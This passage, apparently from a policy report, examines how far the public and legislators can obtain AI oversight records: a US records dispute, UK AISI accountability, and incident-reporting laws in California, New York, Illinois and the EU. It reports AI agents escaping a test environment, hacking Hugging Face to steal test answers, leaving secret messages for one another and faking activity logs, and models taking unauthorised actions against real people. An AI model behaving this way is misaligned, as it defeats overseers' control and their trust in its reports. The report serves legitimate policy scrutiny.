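Another problem is that the exemption covers what the government receives, but the government wrote the framework and showed it to companies. Some passages might still qualify because companies sent back edits to the draft. If an edit proposed a particular way to protect a model from theft, it could be a defensive measure shared with the government. The agency could then withhold that passage, but this would not justify withholding the other pages.

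If a court accepted the broader reading, agencies could label almost any rule about AI security as threat data and withhold it without showing foreseeable harm. Congress would have created that power without discussing it, in an Act meant to encourage companies to report attacks. Protect Democracy had asked for the records partly to inform the debate over renewing that Act, and the government then cited the Act as a reason to keep them secret.

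The case for Exemption 5 depends on which privilege the government invokes. The privilege for internal deliberation is a poor fit, because the White House had announced that the framework was final and officials had shown it to companies with a commercial interest in its terms. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes to the Interior Department as internal government documents, because the tribes were pursuing their own claims to water. The companies' edits probably wouldn't count as internal documents either, for the same reason.

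The presidential communications privilege is more promising for the government because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected it for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which the White House had distributed well beyond the president's advisers. The judge objected to the government operating under what amounted to secret law. Government lawyers could answer that a voluntary framework is not law, since developers can ignore it. Protect Democracy could reply that the framework still governs how officials act.

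Even if parts of the framework are secret, the government's claim that nothing in its seven pages can be released separately is hard to believe. The index has already disclosed the title, and the executive order sets out the 30-day limit. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions but asks it to release the framework's standards, requirements and structure. A judge could quickly test the government's claim by reading the document in private.

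### The draft order

The 24 May draft is probably the record the government has the strongest grounds to withhold. It was written nine days before President Trump signed the final version, and it includes a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Exemption 5 exists largely to protect such documents, because officials might be less frank with their lawyers if rivals or opponents could later read the doubts they raised.

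The government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. The public can therefore see that lawyers discussed the question but not what they concluded. If officials later adopted the lawyers' reasoning as their own policy, Protect Democracy could argue that the draft was no longer protected from disclosure, but adoption would be difficult to prove. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the FBI withhold a legal opinion written by the same Justice Department office because the FBI had not adopted it.

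The foreseeable-harm rule might require the release of a few passages. Any sentence that also appears in the signed order is already public, though comparing the draft with the order could reveal what officials debated. The government could meet most of the public's need by publishing a short statement of the legal authority it relies on, but the Act cannot require it to write one.

### The trusted partners

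The remaining 28 records raise the most difficult conflict between security and accountability. They tell AI companies which organisations the government has cleared to use a covered model before its release. A complete list could help an attacker by showing who has a powerful model and perhaps who does not yet have its protection. Classification rules let officials classify a compilation even if each item in it is harmless alone. The argument for secrecy is therefore stronger for these records than for the framework.

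It would be weaker if officials sent the messages by ordinary email, which they are not supposed to use for classified information. The index describes most of the records as emails but, according to Bot Mutiny, does not identify the network. A sworn statement could also settle which network was used.

The 2015 cybersecurity Act fits these records little better than it fits the framework, because the name of a bank or hospital does not describe a software flaw or an attack. The name might be sensitive because attackers could use it, but that concern belongs under Exemption 1.

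Exemption 4 is more plausible. Companies usually keep their customer lists private, and if ONCD promised to do the same, both conditions in *Argus Leader* are met. But a list of approved customers also records a government decision, because officials chose from the names that developers supplied. The government may still win if it can't disclose that decision without revealing who the customers are. It would have less reason to withhold the name of a partner that the developer had already announced, or an explanation of how officials made their choices.

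The public has a strong interest in how the administration chose its trusted partners. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration had a record of using regulation to play companies off against one another. No evidence has emerged that it chose trusted partners as a favour. But without the names or the criteria, an excluded organisation cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right connections, and nobody else can look for a pattern in the choices.

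The index nevertheless shows that officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules, since the first of these records is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. The next day, according to news coverage cited in Protect Democracy's memorandum, CNBC reported that OpenAI had limited its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The executive order describes officials as helping developers choose partners, but the index, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, refers to partners the government had "cleared", which suggests a more decisive role.

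If Protect Democracy wins everything it has asked for, the public will get the framework, the names of the partners and perhaps the government's legal reasoning, but no test results, because the request did not ask for them. Someone would have to send a new request for those, probably to CAISI or the NSA. That agency could make a stronger case for withholding classified findings and developers' confidential information than ONCD has made for withholding a set of rules.

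## How far can the public and Parliament scrutinise the UK AI Security Institute?

AISI publishes more about its tests than its American counterpart now does, and British law requires officials to weigh the public interest before withholding many kinds of record. But Parliament has never set out in law what AISI must do, what it can demand from developers or what it must report.

### A unit without its own law

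AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity. The government presented a paper on the new institute to Parliament in November 2023, but Parliament did not pass a law to create it. Ministers can therefore rename, move or close it without a vote. They renamed it in February 2025, when the technology secretary told MPs that its staff focused on "serious AI risks with security implications" and not on freedom of speech or bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). No law lets AISI demand a model or a document from a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

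In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), just over three years after its creation. Science went to an enlarged business department, digital government to the culture department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's own office. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the change a mistake, partly because the minister for AI now works across two departments. When AISI's directors published a letter to Burnham at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

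Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, speaks for AISI in Parliament. He holds posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet. It is less clear which select committee, the group of MPs that examines a department, is responsible for scrutinising AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has done most of the questioning in 2026, but its formal remit covers the business department and not the Cabinet Office. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally examined the Cabinet Office. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also writes to Narayan about AI.

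This overlap has not yet protected AISI from questions, since the business committee can call Narayan in his other role and Cabinet Office officials have agreed to appear. But scrutinising AISI is no committee's main job, and a committee that asks a difficult question might find that another is better placed to follow it up.

### What a records request can obtain

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, so anyone can request AISI's records from the Cabinet Office, which normally has 20 working days to answer. Like its American counterpart, the Act does not cover developers. If the department refuses, the requester can complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can order disclosure. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

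Some of the Act's exemptions are absolute, so the department can withhold anything they cover. Under the others, it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. American law has no general public interest test.

| Exemption | What it covers | Public-interest test? | A likely AISI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 23, security bodies | Information that MI5, MI6, GCHQ or another listed body supplied, or that relates to them | No, it is absolute | Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ |
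| Section 24, national security | Other information that the department needs to withhold to safeguard national security | Yes | Questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons |
| Section 27, international relations | Information whose release would harm relations with another state, or that a state supplied in confidence | Yes | Test results from CAISI |
| Section 41, confidence | Information from outside the department whose release would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over | No, it is absolute, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence | A developer's internal safety policy |
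| Section 43, commercial interests | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests | Yes | The design of an unreleased safeguard |

The section 23 exemption can be the hardest to overcome because the department does not have to show that disclosure would do any harm. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. It used the centre's advice to secure its test environments after its own testing incident, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament. The department could probably withhold that advice even if most of it were harmless. The exemption is likely to cover more of AISI's files as its links with the intelligence agencies improve.

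Under the commercial exemption, a department starts by assuming that it should disclose. Under the exemption for confidence, it instead starts by assuming that it should keep its promise of secrecy, but it must still consider whether a court would excuse a breach in the public interest.

The confidence exemption also covers only information obtained from someone else, so it cannot easily cover AISI's own conclusions about a model. In 2006 a tribunal applied this limit to an airport deal between Derry City Council and Ryanair. It held that a contract negotiated between two parties was not information that one had obtained from the other, and ordered the council to release the contract. That reasoning would help someone who asked for AISI's unpublished agreements with developers. The department could still cite commercial harm or national security, but it would then have to weigh the public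 interest.

Much of AISI's work is research, which may give it another ground for delaying disclosure. Section 22A of the Act protects unfinished research intended for publication if early disclosure would probably harm the research or the people involved. This exemption also has a public-interest test, and is harder to justify once the researchers have published or abandoned the project.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) shows how the regulator reviews a national security claim, though the case did not involve AISI. In January 2025 someone asked DSIT for reports that a contractor had written for its disinformation team in the week before the 2024 general election. The department had deleted all but one, which it refused to release, saying it could not redact the report safely. It also withheld the number of times the team had referred content to social media companies in June 2024. After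 the requester complained to the ICO, the department released a redacted version of the report and disclosed that the team had made ten referrals that month.

The ICO read the full report and upheld the remaining redactions. It read section 24 as requiring a real possibility that disclosure would undermine national security, but the harm need not be direct or immediate. Secrecy has to be reasonably necessary, which is a lower bar than essential. The department made some of its arguments in confidence, so the requester could not answer them.

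The complaint produced information that the department had said it could not safely release, but the process took ten months. A Cabinet minister can also sign a certificate that settles whether section 23 or section 24 applies, and a requester can challenge it only before a tribunal.

A request for the names of developers that had refused to let AISI test a model before release would be a good test of these rules. The department could not rely on section 41 unless a developer had told AISI of its refusal in confidence. The developer might claim commercial harm, but the public has a strong interest in knowing which companies reject voluntary testing. But if the developer had refused because the White House asked it to, the department could argue that naming it would damage relations with the United States.

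### Records from a foreign partner

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together on testing and share information. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and several national institutes use AISI's testing software. Cooperation means no country has to build every test itself, and it may help a smaller institute find a flaw it would have missed.

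Records can also be harder to obtain when they contain information that another state supplied in confidence. Section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act protects this information without requiring the department to show that releasing it would do harm. The protection lasts as long as the terms of supply require secrecy, or as long as the other government could reasonably expect it. CAISI's confidential results would qualify.

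A public-interest test still applies, but the department can argue that disclosure would make a partner less willing to share in future. Where the department does have to show harm to relations, the bar is fairly low. In a 2008 case about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, a tribunal held that disclosure causes harm if it makes relations more difficult or calls for a diplomatic response to limit the damage.

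The legal protection of a finding from disclosure can depend on how it reached AISI. If AISI and CAISI separately discovered the same flaw in a model, the Cabinet Office would have to justify withholding AISI's notes on security or commercial grounds. It could withhold CAISI's notes just because a foreign government had supplied them in confidence, if the public-interest test allowed. If the US National Security Agency found the flaw and told GCHQ, which told AISI, the exemption would be absolute.

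The United States similarly protects information it receives from Britain. American classification rules presume that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages national security. Each government can therefore truthfully say that the other's findings are not its own to release, and neither legislature can summon the other country's officials to ask about them.

These rules do not prevent joint publication if both governments want it. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, so a British official might now risk losing its trust by publishing shared findings.

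### What happened when MPs asked questions

According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, MPs on the science committee reported as early as May 2024, in AISI's first year, that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. They asked the next government to identify any that had refused. Research Professional News dates the report to 28 May, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election.

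In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

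AISI had not refused to attend. Its parent department was being broken up that summer, and its staff were investigating the incident in which models being tested had contacted real people. But Byrne said the meeting was central to gathering the evidence the committee needed to conclude its inquiry.

The minister answered more quickly but revealed little. Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. A week later, Narayan (2026) replied that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, but had published an article in The Times, which he enclosed. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

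AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, on the last of three panels listed in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel included former employees of AI companies and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. On the second panel, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about how they work with AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared on the third with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, and a director general from the business department.

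This order let MPs put former employees' warnings to the companies and then question the officials who test those companies' models. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the committee's account, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

A hearing like this requires no legal power over developers' files, but it depends on what witnesses are willing to say. Under government guidance, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of ministers. A minister could therefore tell AISI's director to avoid a subject, and MPs would struggle to know what they had missed.

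### The November report

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or independent verification of developers' safety claims. It also found no mandatory incident reporting, no power to halt a deployment and too little protection for whistleblowers.

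The committee objected mainly that the voluntary system does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The developer decides in such disagreements, but the committee wanted those decisions to rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

AISI, a state testing institute, independently checks some of developers' safety claims, but only for the models it receives and within the limits of what developers show it. It has no duty to tell the public whether a particular claim held up. MPs reading a developer's safety report therefore cannot assume that AISI has confirmed it, even if they know that AISI tested the model.

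A legal right of access would have limits. As the committee acknowledged, most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch elsewhere first. The voluntary system proved vulnerable in September, when AISI lost access at the White House's request and, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, waited 17 days to get it back. A British statute might have given developers a legal reason to resist that request, or it might have put them under conflicting pressure from two governments.

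The committee described AISI as "not a regulator", and AISI seems content with that. In October, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hoped to help developers agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, and that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

Others want a separate regulator with the missing powers. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed one that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute thought AISI had world-class technical skill but too little connection to anyone who could act on its findings.

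The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while an earlier AI bill was being drafted, also favoured keeping AISI as an independent body with no regulatory role. A practical reason for this separation is that developers may show researchers weaknesses they would hide from an enforcer. But if AISI had to pass everything it learned to the regulator, developers would soon treat AISI as they treat the regulator.

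The government has defended the present system. Asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that AISI had already tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers. The following April he said that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems where people use them, while AISI builds the evidence on risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Regulating AI where it is used makes sense for a medical tool, which a health regulator understands better than a general AI regulator would, but it works less well for a model that could help attack many industries at once, or that escapes during testing before anyone has used it.

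Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) records that by October the government had not introduced that legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

AISI's focus on security leaves other harms to existing regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates these regulators' work and that some people harmed by AI would get no redress. A person who loses a job because of a biased AI system could not turn to AISI, even if it had tested the underlying model well.

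### Who can read the secret files?

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines secret work. Its members come from both Houses and can read classified material that other MPs cannot. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and can remove sensitive passages from their reports after consulting the committee.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with other security work listed in a memorandum agreed with the prime minister. The 2013 version names particular units in the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. AISI did not exist then, so its move to the Cabinet Office does not automatically bring it within the committee's remit. The committee has complained repeatedly that ministers let security work spread into other departments without extending the memorandum to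 cover it.

The Intelligence and Security Committee can still examine GCHQ's side of any joint work with AISI, including advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could ask what the centre told AISI about the security of its tests, but would have a weaker claim to AISI's records of what it did with the advice. If the prime minister added AISI to the committee's memorandum of understanding, its members could read test results too dangerous to publish, though they would need technical help to judge them.

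The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has a statutory right to any documents held by government departments that it reasonably needs for its work. It could therefore read AISI's agreements with developers, compare AISI's findings with its publications, and check how often AISI retested a model after a developer claimed to have fixed a flaw.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's last annual report, say that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. An auditor could find out how many of them AISI had confirmed as fixed. The audit office cannot question the merits of government policy, so it could report that voluntary access was producing poor results but not that ministers should make it compulsory. It also has no right to see files that only a developer holds.

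The audit office reports to the Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs can question a department's top official about its spending. AISI accounts for a small part of a large department's budget, so an auditor choosing subjects by the sums involved would have little reason to examine it.

### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a separate public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's 4 September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

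Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford hold both positions, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She did not allege that Clifford had passed anything on. She also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal (stepping out of particular decisions).

Recusal works best when the conflict concerns a single decision, such as whether to fund a company's rival. But a chair also influences which fields the agency enters and whom it hires, and those choices could matter to Anthropic even when no application before the board mentions it. However, an agency that excluded everyone with ties to industry would lose people who understand the technology it funds.

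The public has fewer ways to check how well ARIA's safeguards work than AISI's, because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when creating it in 2022. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation. The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts, and MPs can question the minister, but a journalist cannot use the Act to ask ARIA for its record of Clifford's recusals.

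The question would become more relevant to AISI if it worked with ARIA as Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest. They want the two bodies to develop ways of verifying what AI systems and agents do, with AISI helping to choose research priorities and lending its technical staff. AISI tests Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would have a commercial interest in which methods the two bodies chose.

Like Clifford, Anthropic's witness at the October hearing, Lord Booth-Smith, moved to the company from Downing Street. He was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded AISI. Such moves are legal and fairly common. They give developers staff who know how officials think, while AISI's contacts with those developers remain mostly private.

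### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes much evidence about AI in general. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, so researchers can examine its methods and use them on models already on sale.

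AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined findings from two years of tests. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called it the most robust public evidence so far from any government body on how quickly frontier AI was advancing. Models had shown early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Eight months later, AISI reported that models in one of its own tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Because both findings were public, anyone could see how quickly the earlier one had gone out of date.

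This evidence helps Parliament decide whether AI needs new laws. It is less useful for judging AISI, because trends do not show which developers withheld a model, which flaws they left unfixed or whether AISI softened a warning.

AISI came closer to accounting for its conduct when it reported on its own incident. It stopped the relevant tests, investigated and published its findings, and it is now restricting internet access and monitoring evaluations as they happen. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented that incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which implies that AISI's precautions had fallen short. But AISI had investigated itself, and neither its report nor the minister's statement gave MPs the underlying logs to check its account against.

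## Do laws that require developers to report make anything public?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents to a government. Under these laws, that duty is separate from any duty to inform the public. The three American laws require developers to publish their general safety policies, but incident reports go to an agency, which may not have to release them.

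### California's public and confidential documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

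Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the original for five years, but they do not have to send it to anyone.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The standard report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

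The emergency office must review each report. It or the state's attorney general may pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act, so the public cannot use that law to obtain them. Officials do not have to show that disclosure would do harm. The exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the developer has fixed the problem.

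From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report containing anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If developers report only one or two incidents in a year, the office may have to leave out nearly everything useful to avoid identifying the companies involved.

California restricts information about internal use even more tightly. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know may read it. The provision that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention these summaries, and neither does the one that creates the annual report. A warning that an unreleased model can evade its developer's monitoring might therefore reach only a few emergency officials.

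Two other provisions could keep a report from reaching the state. The emergency office may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to the state. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's testing agreements count as contracts and forbid a developer to share a finding, the developer could be exempt from reporting it to the state. The text of the agreements is not public, so Californians cannot check whether they contain such terms.

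### The first test of SB 53

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

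SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the hack. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack arguably involved deception outside such a test, but that the increase in catastrophic risk would be hard to prove.

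The state agreed that the hack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported more evidence of deception, saying that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The office did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

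The public learned about the hack from the companies and from the outside investigators OpenAI let in. Those investigators, METR and Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own investigation found its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. These findings include much more than SB 53's four-part report would have contained. But OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked.

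Outsiders could not even establish whether OpenAI had told the federal government. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She noted that when the law passed, none of the companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. The public therefore cannot tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing reportable happened or that developers failed to report.

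People can check the published documents more easily. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the company's own framework, according to a Fortune article by Nolan (2026). The group could make its case without access to confidential files because OpenAI had published both its promises and an account of what it did. However, only the attorney general can act on such a complaint, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

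The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He can use a subpoena to demand logs and emails that SB 53 does not require a developer to submit. Evidence in a lawsuit can become public unless a judge seals it or the parties settle first, so the case may eventually reveal more about the hack than an incident report would have.

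OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. With this change, the law would probably cover a similar hack. But the report would still go to the emergency office, and the public would be unable to request it.

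### Faster reports and outside audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials will learn of an incident sooner than in California, but not necessarily in more detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for reports in both states. Arnold and Llerena found that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so a second Hugging Face hack might not be reportable in any of them.

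The original New York bill would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans while the public saw a redacted version. In the final law, developers send their reports to the new office instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The attorney general can still sue, but private citizens cannot. Government Technology reported that the office will assess large developers and issue annual reports. These could tell the public more than California's combined figures if they discuss individual companies. New York's general records law already lets agencies withhold any trade secrets in the incident reports, along with anything that could endanger a person's life or safety.

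Illinois's law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they comply. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

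The state also gets a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, the developer sends this version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Officials may therefore start with no more information than the public has. The attorney general could probably demand the full version in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that something important was missing.

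Legislators amended the bill to protect proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic, the emergency management agency and others, according to the local radio station My Rewind 93.5. This protection may improve the audits, because developers will show auditors more if they trust them with trade secrets. That benefit does not explain why a state agency that could be bound to secrecy should receive the redacted version. Still, the report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so a reader could notice if an auditor had agreed to limits like those OpenAI set for METR.

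Illinois developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred. The report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general, who can seek penalties, therefore learns of the incident directly, whereas in California the report goes first to the emergency office. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force in early December 2026, so neither had produced any compulsory reports.

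### What the European AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These include a single death, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

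The deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Follow-up reports must explain the chain of events and the root cause. Meta chose not to sign the code in 2025, but developers that do not sign must still meet the Act's general duty.

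The five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks, so the Hugging Face hack fits the European rules better than the American ones. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the two models was unreleased, so a developer could argue that it owed no report on that model.

Developers that sign the code also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each covered model. They have to publish summaries only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material. California requires large developers to publish a summary for every new frontier model. The European office therefore receives much more information than California's does, but the European public has a weaker guarantee of seeing any of it.

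The AI Office can demand further documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date only from August 2026. The Act does not require the office to publish the incident reports it receives or a regular summary of them, so the public may not learn how often developers have reported incidents.

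Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects national security and the integrity of investigations. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets European authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. An American agency with such an agreement could therefore read reports withheld from European journalists.

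The journalist could still ask for the documents, because Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request them from the Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A dissatisfied requester can ask the Commission to reconsider, and can then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

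It is uncertain how this would work for AI safety reports. EU courts let the Commission presume that its files on company mergers are confidential without examining each document. But in 2020 the Court of Justice refused to apply such a presumption to clinical reports that drug companies had given the European Medicines Agency. It expected the companies to explain how releasing specific passages would harm them. The AI Office would prefer its reports to be treated like merger files, especially during an investigation. A requester could reply that a report on a finished model is more like the clinical reports. Either way, the requester can argue that the public interest should prevail, which California's exemption does not allow.

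| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Redactions in what developers publish | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Much as in California | The same four grounds, for audits | Commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
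| Confidentiality of reports to officials | Exempt from the Public Records Act | Records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and dangerous details | Records law protects trade secrets | Article 78, with access requests under Regulation 1049/2001 |
| Regular public information | Developers' frameworks and model summaries; anonymised annual incident report to the Legislature and governor from 2027 | Developers' frameworks and model summaries; annual reports by the new office | Developers' frameworks and model summaries; redacted audits from 2028 | Summaries of developers' frameworks and model reports where necessary |

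### Why legislators chose confidentiality

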